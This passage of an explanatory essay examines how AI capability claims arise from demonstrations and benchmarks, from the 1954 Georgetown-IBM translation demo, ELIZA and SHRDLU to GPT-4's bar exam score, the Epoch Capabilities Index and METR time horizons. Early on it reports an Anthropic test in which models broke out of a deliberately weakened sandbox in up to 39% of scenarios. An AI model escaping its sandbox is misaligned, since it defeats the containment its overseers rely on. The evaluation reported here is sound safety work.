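Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and separated finding a flaw in a program from developing an exploit, a working way to use a known flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned the two skills together. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's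 GPT-5.5, released sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, was about 3 months ahead.

Epoch was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

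Some of the disagreement came from the name. Epoch found that "Mythos Preview" covered two versions, an early one from partway through development and a much stronger one that the Glasswing partners received. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, so people who said the two models were equal were right about the version they had in mind.

It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was a jump in general ability. Anthropic publishes its own variant of Epoch's index, which includes some private benchmarks and puts Mythos clearly above the trend of earlier Claude models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam that converts Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and puts Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, which would mean Anthropic had caught up after a long period behind. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the conversion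 means much. thezvi thinks it is right to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, because Claude models have consistently done worse on the index than OpenAI's, and Mythos would share whatever weakness caused that.

Mythos Preview was a poor candidate for a reference system by the standards that GPT-4 set. Hardly anyone could use it, its name had no number, and a serious rival appeared within weeks. Epoch lists its early version without a score on the general index. Claude Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 161.0, just below the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

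Mythos Preview became famous largely because Anthropic withheld it. *After Mythos*, from the policy organisation ARI, suggests that the model may be the first leading one in years that its developer thought too dangerous for general release. It also reports that senior US financial officials met the heads of major banks about the model within days. GPT-2 had become famous in a similar way. Withholding a model can evidently draw as much attention as releasing it, but it also stops most people from checking claims about it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the public was left to wonder between April and June what the new class of model could do.

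### What people mean by "Mythos-class"

Anthropic uses "Mythos-class" for a tier of products above its Opus models. The first version for general use was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. According to The Decoder, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that models of this class are powerful enough to pose real risks, so the company itself uses the label to indicate danger as well as price.

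Journalists picked up the term and varied it. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) uses "Mythos-tier" in its first sentence, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) uses "Mythos-class" below the headline. Both articles are about an Anthropic product, so the variation does little harm.

Policy writers needed a term that could apply to any company's models. ARI wants developers of models with "Mythos-level significance" to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that a "Mythos-like model" with open weights would be so expensive to run that far fewer people could use it than could download it. Big Technology grouped Mythos with a forthcoming OpenAI model, code-named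 Spud, in a new class defined mainly by the models' larger size.

These meanings refer to different systems. Claude Fable 5.2 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos-class tier, but when its safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer who pays for a Mythos-class model can therefore get an Opus model's answer on the kind of task that made Mythos famous.

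Claude Opus 5.5 is the opposite case. It belongs to the lower tier, but with its safeguards switched off it rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software flaws in a test by Anthropic. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) adds that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more flaws than Mythos 5.1, which implies that the older model scored about 78%, less than Opus 5.5. Mediasat also cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are roughly equal on its other tests of this ability. By November, a model's tier no longer reliably showed whether it was better at finding flaws.

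"GPT-4 class" was also vague, but anyone with a subscription could try GPT-4 and form a view of what the label meant. Most people have to judge what "Mythos-class" means from published tests and the developer's claims.

### Whether a later model has displaced it

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview after nine weeks with Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cybersecurity. On a test of complete simulated attacks that Epoch cites, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 came out later in the year.

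Mythos Preview has also largely dropped out of new comparisons, after serving as a reference point for a few months, much less time than GPT-4. In Anthropic's November test of how often models break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, the oldest model was Mythos 5, which broke out in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, compares its new flagship with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

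No later model seems to have replaced Mythos as a landmark yet. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are far more capable, but neither name has become a common label for a class of models from different companies. In a results table from late 2026, "Mythos" usually means version 5.2, but in an argument about when AI became dangerous to computer security, it usually means the model that Anthropic withheld in April.

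## From a demonstration or an exam score to a claim about ability

Most people know Claude Mythos Preview, like most famous AI systems, only from reports of a few things it did. A developer or tester chooses some tasks, and the system does them. Observers consider what a person would need to know to do the same tasks, and credit the system with that knowledge. Over time they forget the tasks and remember only a general claim about the system's ability.

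Inferring a broader ability from a demonstration or an exam score works well for people. Someone who can translate a Russian sentence about geometry can almost certainly translate one about geography, because learning Russian prepares a person for both. A machine may translate the first sentence using a method that doesn't work for the second.

### Three early programs

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, and a computer printed English translations almost at once. One of them was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page.

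Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how the program worked. IBM and Georgetown University gave it a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, with at most two English equivalents each, and six rules for choosing between equivalents and changing the word order. For example, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" when the ending was *-a* and as "coal" when it was *-ya*.

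Most of the 60 or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore." About 20 dealt with law, politics and other subjects, and journalists preferred these. But the researchers had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those 20, so those sentences were the worst guide to what the program could do with new text. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins points out that the English was so fluent because of these narrow limits, since the dictionary contained only translations that suited the chosen sentences.

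The newspapers mentioned the demonstration's small scale, but they also printed a forecast by Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. According to one report, he expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times its rules, and nothing in the demonstration supported such a ratio. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

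ALPAC, a committee set up by the funders of American translation research, used the demonstration as a reference point in its official report in 1966. It observed that people had to edit the output of Georgetown's later systems heavily, whereas the 1954 output had needed no editing. This made it look as if a decade of work had made machine translation worse. Hutchins calls the comparison invalid because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences that its designers had picked.

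ELIZA was simpler still. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program looked for keywords, used them to split up the user's sentence, and put some of the pieces into a new one. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA took the word between "you" and "me" and replied, "What makes you think I hate you?" It would have done the same with any other verb. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on."

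Weizenbaum's best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. When a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the therapist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumptions, so they supplied both the knowledge and the purpose themselves. In an account that Seton Hill University reproduces, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the records of everyone's conversations, and he was shocked that such a simple program could get people to reveal personal information. Her anger doesn't necessarily show that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people would also object to an employer reading their diary.

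SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT from 1968 to 1970, did much more. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks, and a user could type instructions and questions in ordinary English. Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* notes that it could discuss the "motives" of its actions. It could do this because it recorded the goal of each movement.

In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) acknowledged the restriction that made SHRDLU possible. People draw on all kinds of knowledge when they use language, and he couldn't give a program all of it, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world to talk about". Teaching notes from the University of Malta add that SHRDLU knew only about blocks, and very little about those. Winograd later recalled that it would probably handle a request close to one in his published dialogue, but that nobody had tried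 to make it reliable enough for a stranger to use.

Many researchers took SHRDLU as a sign that computers would soon understand language in general. A forum post, *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, argues that their mistake wasn't obvious at the time. This seems fair, because SHRDLU could connect words with objects and plans, while ELIZA had none of the understanding its users credited it with. Researchers had to try SHRDLU's method on larger subjects to discover that it didn't extend to them.

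### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the habit of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to full intelligence. He credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the habit to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Anyone measuring the monkey's height would see steady progress until it reached the top of the tree, but it could not reach the moon by climbing.

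In 1960, Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program would correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toys. To see that "pen" means a playpen, a reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and extra grammar rules don't supply that knowledge.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and scornful reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In it he mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was eventually proved right. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people.

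A better reply to Dreyfus is that some first steps do lead to larger successes. The minimax programs of the 1950s led to Deep Blue through decades of faster search, and Dreyfus himself lost to an MIT chess program in 1967. Coles could extrapolate the progress of chess programs in 1994 because he had 20 years of ratings on one scale, while Dostert had only one afternoon's output. Dreyfus's argument is strong against a forecast based on a single success and much weaker against one based on a long series of measurements, although even a long series can't rule out that progress will stop soon after the last measurement.

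The argument also does not show that a goal is out of reach. Bar-Hillel was right about the methods he knew, but current language models handle his sentence correctly using a different one. They learn from huge amounts of text, a method that has almost nothing in common with the six rules of 1954.

### Brooks on performance and competence

Dreyfus considered what one success implies about future systems, while Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory, asks what it implies about the system that succeeded. Brooks distinguishes *performance*, which is doing a particular task well, from *competence*, the wider ability that a person who did the task would have.

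Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, denies that chess programs have anything near human competence at chess, though he accepts that they play better than any human. His reasons are that they can't explain why a type of move is good, or teach a person except by being an opponent. He makes the same point about a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program might give a jumble of baby parts the same label, and it couldn't help a robot pick up the baby.

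In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks added the example of a program that labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who gave that label could also say what shape a frisbee is and whether people can eat one, but the program could not.

This example is out of date, because GPT-4 and later models can both label the photograph and answer the questions about frisbees. A critic who responds with some other missing ability may have a good point, but may also be repeating the AI effect. In a later essay, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks says that language models "cannot reason at all". His warning against overestimating systems has held up better than this denial. It is hard to describe how Mythos Preview completed its attack on a simulated network without using the word "reasoning" or a close synonym.

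The best reply to Brooks accepts his distinction between performance and competence but adds that poor performance can also mislead. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A student can do well in an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of nerves. They argue that people who study language models almost always watch for success without competence and neglect failure despite competence.

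In one example, researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

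Researchers still disagree about whether language models can really reason by analogy. The models can solve puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but they do worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Some researchers conclude from this that the models can't reason by analogy. Others reply that the scrambled version requires counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a program that runs code.

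This defence can be abused, because a model's admirers can blame any failure on something other than the ability being tested. Lampinen's case is convincing because he removed the suspected obstacle and the scores went up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly concludes that neither passing nor failing one test settles whether a model has a capacity.

Millière and Rathkopf also reject the idea that a competent system has to work as people do. They would call a model competent at addition if it has learned a general procedure, even one no human would use, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums. By this standard a chess program is competent at choosing moves. Brooks would still say it lacks competence at chess, because he counts explaining and teaching the game as part of that competence. Both uses of the word are reasonable, but people who hear that a machine plays better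 than the champion are likely to assume it has the other abilities on Brooks's list too.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Some of the researchers who ran the test were from Casetext, a legal technology company that stood to gain from a good result. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that Casetext and its partners at Stanford called the result "a watershed moment".

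The Uniform Bar Exam has a maximum of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* describes Arizona's threshold of 273 as high.

The examiners don't publish percentiles, so *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) tried to find where the "top 10%" came from. The closest match was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. People who failed in July often try again in February, and they tend to score lower. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The table gives GPT-4's percentile in each comparison group, which is the percentage of people in that group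 who scored below it.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 287.6 for first-time candidates. On that assumption 31% of them score below 270 and fail, and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4's percentile among those who pass is therefore

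(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 0.45, or the 45th.

His abstract gives the 48th, but in his own table that is the figure for a score of 300.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a fair comparison for the claim that GPT-4 does better than most people who sit the exam. Those who passed are a better group for the claim that it knows as much law as a lawyer, although they had little reason to aim much higher than the pass mark. The February candidates do not seem to be the right group for any claim. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, still holds because its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

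The writing score is less certain than the multiple-choice score, which Martínez reproduced almost exactly. The original graders had no official marking guide and no reported training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers whose marks were unpublished, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. A score only nine points lower on the writing portion would have put GPT-4 in the 24th percentile of first-time candidates for that portion.

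The score also depended on the instructions. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5% of the same questions right. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

Correcting the comparison with people lowers the estimate of GPT-4's level considerably, but GPT-4 still clearly did much better on this exam than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI put the improvement at 80 percentile points, from the 10th to the 90th. Martínez's estimate for first-time candidates is 60 points, from the 2nd to the 62nd.

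In 2023, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave GPT-4 grades between C− and B on law school finals. In 2025, they tested OpenAI's o3 on eight finals at the University of Maryland, and its grades ranged from B to A+. Later models have evidently overcome much of GPT-4's weakness in legal writing, at least in exams. But exam results may not predict good legal work. Martínez notes that the bar exam doesn't test the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

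### The "Sparks" paper

About a week after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at the research arm of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

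"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on made-up tasks that it was unlikely to have met, because it might have seen the questions from standard benchmarks in training. The researchers asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable one. To check that it hadn't copied the code, they deleted the part that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

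New tasks are a good defence against memorisation, and the horn test was clever, but there were problems with how the tasks were chosen and judged. Readers can't tell how many tasks the researchers tried before settling on these, and most of the tasks had no scoring rule. Bubeck and colleagues conceded that their approach was subjective and informal. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, so critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't check which tasks were new to the model.

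Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same system, because Microsoft's researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that the public never received. The researchers reported that its drawings of unicorns got worse as OpenAI trained it further for safety. The paper is good evidence that this version could do some surprising things at least once. It is much weaker evidence of general ability, because showing that would require success on tasks the researchers hadn't picked.

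The paper also described failures, including mistakes in simple arithmetic and in tasks that required planning. Reasoning models now handle most of these easily. Neither the successes nor the failures in the paper show what current models can do.

### "PhD-level" and uneven abilities

The description "PhD-level" comes largely from GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored about 78% on the hardest part, against about 70% for experts with doctorates. OpenAI added that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects. When the company launched GPT-5 eleven months later, Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject, without repeating that qualification.

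A doctorate is mainly evidence that someone can do research, which includes finding a question worth asking and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. GPQA tests neither skill. Answering its questions correctly is still a reasonable sign of such skills in a person, because people usually acquire the knowledge and the skills together, but a language model can acquire the knowledge from text without the skills.

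No single human equivalent fits a system whose abilities are very uneven. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 scored in the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported scores around the 54th percentile on the writing section of a graduate admissions test and between the 8th and 22nd on a school exam in English literature. The groups of candidates differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but few people would score so unevenly. A label based on GPT-4's best result would badly mislead someone who wanted it to write an essay on a poem. An average would not describe any of the results, and it would depend on which exams were included.

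Newer models are better at almost everything, but their abilities are still uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has a poor rating for software engineering. This unevenness is also a problem for school-age comparisons, such as the preschooler-to-high-schooler scale some forecasters use.

This is less of a problem when comparing language models with each other. Models learn in similar ways from similar text, so a model that does better than another on one benchmark usually does better on many others. "Better than GPT-5" is therefore more useful than "PhD-level" for predicting a new model's results, although it can still be wrong about a particular task.

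### What the public and experts see

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 and published a comparison in April 2025. Almost all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had used one, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful.

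The experts may have been better at using chatbots, or had more suitable work for them. They may also have been biased in favour of their own field. The survey can't separate these explanations. It also asked about chatbots in general, so it can't show how much people based their answers on the particular version they had used.

Usage figures suggest that people's opinions of AI depend partly on which version they have used. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the standard paid plan. Before then, hardly any free users regularly used the kind of model that led the benchmarks. An expert who called AI excellent at mathematics and a free user who had watched ChatGPT get a sum wrong could both have been right about the model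 they had in mind. The evidence is indirect because the figures measure what people used, not how they formed their opinions.

*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, an interview study of journalism and communication students, found that they mostly compared themselves with AI one task at a time. One student, who had spent two and a half hours on a news story and then watched a model produce three well-organised versions in seconds, conceded that it was better at standard news writing. When a task depended on knowing a community or its way of speaking, students didn't necessarily take fluent text as a sign of greater skill. They knew what the work involved, so they could see which parts of it the model had done. The reporters at IBM's headquarters in 1954 were much less able to see this, because few of them are likely to have known Russian.

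## How old and new systems are placed on one scale

No single test can compare GPT-2 with a model from 2026, because each benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On WinoGrande, an older benchmark about what words in short sentences refer to, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right.

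Researchers can compare two models that have no test in common if other models took both tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, while a model released between them took both. The middle model's results indicate how much harder the hard test is, which lets researchers estimate how far apart the old and new models are. This method, called item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

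Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, or about a fifth. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks together well.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of this work. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI uses one formula:

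expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

*Capability* is the model's value on the index. *Difficulty* is the benchmark's position on the same scale, set at the capability where a model should score 50%. *Slope* is how sharply the expected score rises around that point. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come out near 1, and large negative numbers come out near 0.

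Elo's chess formula has the same shape, but it compares two players rather than an AI system and a benchmark. It also uses one slope for every game, whereas Epoch estimates a separate slope for each benchmark.

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It is an earlier test than ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5, at 150, is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.21 gives 0.966, and σ(0.966) is about 0.72, so a model at GPT-5's level should score about 72% on ARC-AGI.

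The table repeats the calculation for other values. It also includes WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, which has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08.

| Value on the index | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 2% | 17% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 167 | 99% | 85% |
| 173.4 (Fable 5.2) | 99.7% | 90% |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, and poorly otherwise. A model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. But between index scores of 167 and 173.4, the expected ARC-AGI score rises by less than one percentage point, a difference that a few faulty puzzles could hide. WeirdML is less sensitive in the middle of its range but still distinguishes models at those two levels.

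The same formula can link an old model to a new one through a middle model that took both models' tests. Suppose an easy test and a hard test each have a slope of 0.1. The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The middle model scores 95% on the easy test and 5% on the hard one. Since σ(2.94) is 0.95, its capability is 2.94 / 0.1, or about 29 points, above the easy test's difficulty and the same distance below the hard test's. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is about 59 points above the old model's.

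This estimate is fragile because the middle model's scores are both near the flat ends of the curve. If it had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the estimated gap would have been 64 points. Models that score in the middle of the range on both tests link them much better, and Epoch reduces the problem further by using many models at once.

### How two models fix the scale

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. If Epoch added 50 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the expected scores. The expected scores would also stay the same if Epoch doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale's starting point and unit size by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

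Ho and colleagues made a different choice. They gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, GPT-5 at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. Moving GPT-4 to the scale of the index takes one line:

130 + 20 × (1.60 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 125.

This is approximate, because Epoch has since changed its data and statistical method. But it puts GPT-4 about 25 points below GPT-5, so the 126 in the table is roughly GPT-4's level.

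Ho and colleagues suggest that people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 can treat the difference between them as a unit. Fable 5.2 is a little less than one unit above GPT-5. But they also point out that people's impressions of a model are often vague, and that someone who knew a future model was two units ahead still wouldn't know which tasks it could do.

The scale's starting point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130. Epoch AI could have scored the same two models 0 and 20. Epoch AI says equal differences are supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, although other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. In the formula, a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds of a correct answer on ARC-AGI (the expected share right divided by the share wrong) by about 8.

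Epoch defines the scale by fixing the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two scores have no margin of error. Epoch still can't be certain how much better GPT-5 is than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that uncertainty appears in the scores of all the other models.

The index fixes two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose one plausible fit of the data puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.8, GPT-5 at 2.6 and a third model at 2.2. The third model is halfway between the anchors, so it gets 140 on the index. Another plausible fit puts the three at 1.7, 2.7 and 2.3. The third model is then six-tenths of the way up from the lower anchor, so it gets 142. Only the third model's index value differs between the two fits.

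### The current version of the index

Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. The published figure for a model is the average of its plausible values, with an interval that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch assumes almost nothing about capability in advance and gives the method no information about release dates, developers or training compute, so newer models come out higher only if they scored better.

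The method also takes into account that some benchmarks are noisier than others and that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they should vary by only about 2 around an expected 99%.

A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after Epoch adjusts the benchmarks to a common range. According to the formula, ARC-AGI should produce a score between 10% and 90% only for models between about 135 and 156 on the index. For WeirdML, the index range is about 118 to 173, and Fable 5.2 is just above it at 173.4.

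The index has no maximum, but Epoch must keep adding harder tests to place new models on it. When nearly every model fails a very new benchmark, most of its scores are at the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

Some scores in Epoch AI's index come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI limits this bias by also running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for developers who train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, so the index probably overestimates some models.

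### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times people on each task and uses that time, rather than the models' results, as the measure of difficulty. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the easiest is to pick the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Another task, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster on graphics chips.

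The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks them down into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks from a collection called HCAST, five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, and 66 very short software tasks.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years' experience and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

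The human times have errors in both directions. In the original study, people failed more than a third of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. This probably leads it to underestimate the length of hard tasks, and therefore the models' horizons.

But the workers were also new to the material. On a few real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

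A person who works eight-hour days does not necessarily have an eight-hour time horizon. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human workers, who were paid for up to eight hours a task, they got a horizon of about 1.5 hours. They consider this too low, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

### Adding short tasks for GPT-2 and GPT-3

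METR's first measurements used only HCAST and RE-Bench, whose tasks take people at least a minute. Models released before 2023 failed all of them, so METR could not measure any difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also had only two models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, which made the early part of the trend very uncertain.

METR therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing a file, completing a word of code or doing a simple sum. The writers didn't run any models on the tasks while writing them, to avoid favouring tasks that particular models could do. METR's usual way of timing people added several seconds to each task, which is too much error when an answer takes two seconds, so its own staff did these tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose a response.

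GPT-2 succeeded on enough of the short tasks to get a horizon of two seconds. It couldn't attempt the longer ones because it can't take in enough text to work with METR's software. Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all of them, which seems safe since the much better GPT-3 scored zero on those tasks.

The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested a later model that OpenAI described as equivalent. Epoch, comparing the generations, noted that METR's estimate for GPT-4 was 36 times its estimate for GPT-3. This implies an estimate of about nine seconds for GPT-3 on the original tasks.

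These two values are less reliable than the later ones. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and the fitted curve doesn't account for that. Success rates also jump at one minute, the boundary between the short tasks and the longer ones. METR timed different people in different ways for the two sets of tasks, so part of the measured gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 may come from the change of test.

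### From a horizon to a chance of success

The formula for a model with horizon *h* on a task of length *t* is

chance of success = σ(slope × (log *h* − log *t*)).

When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the slope. For any other length, the chance of success depends on the slope and on the base of the logarithm, which the original paper writes just as "log".

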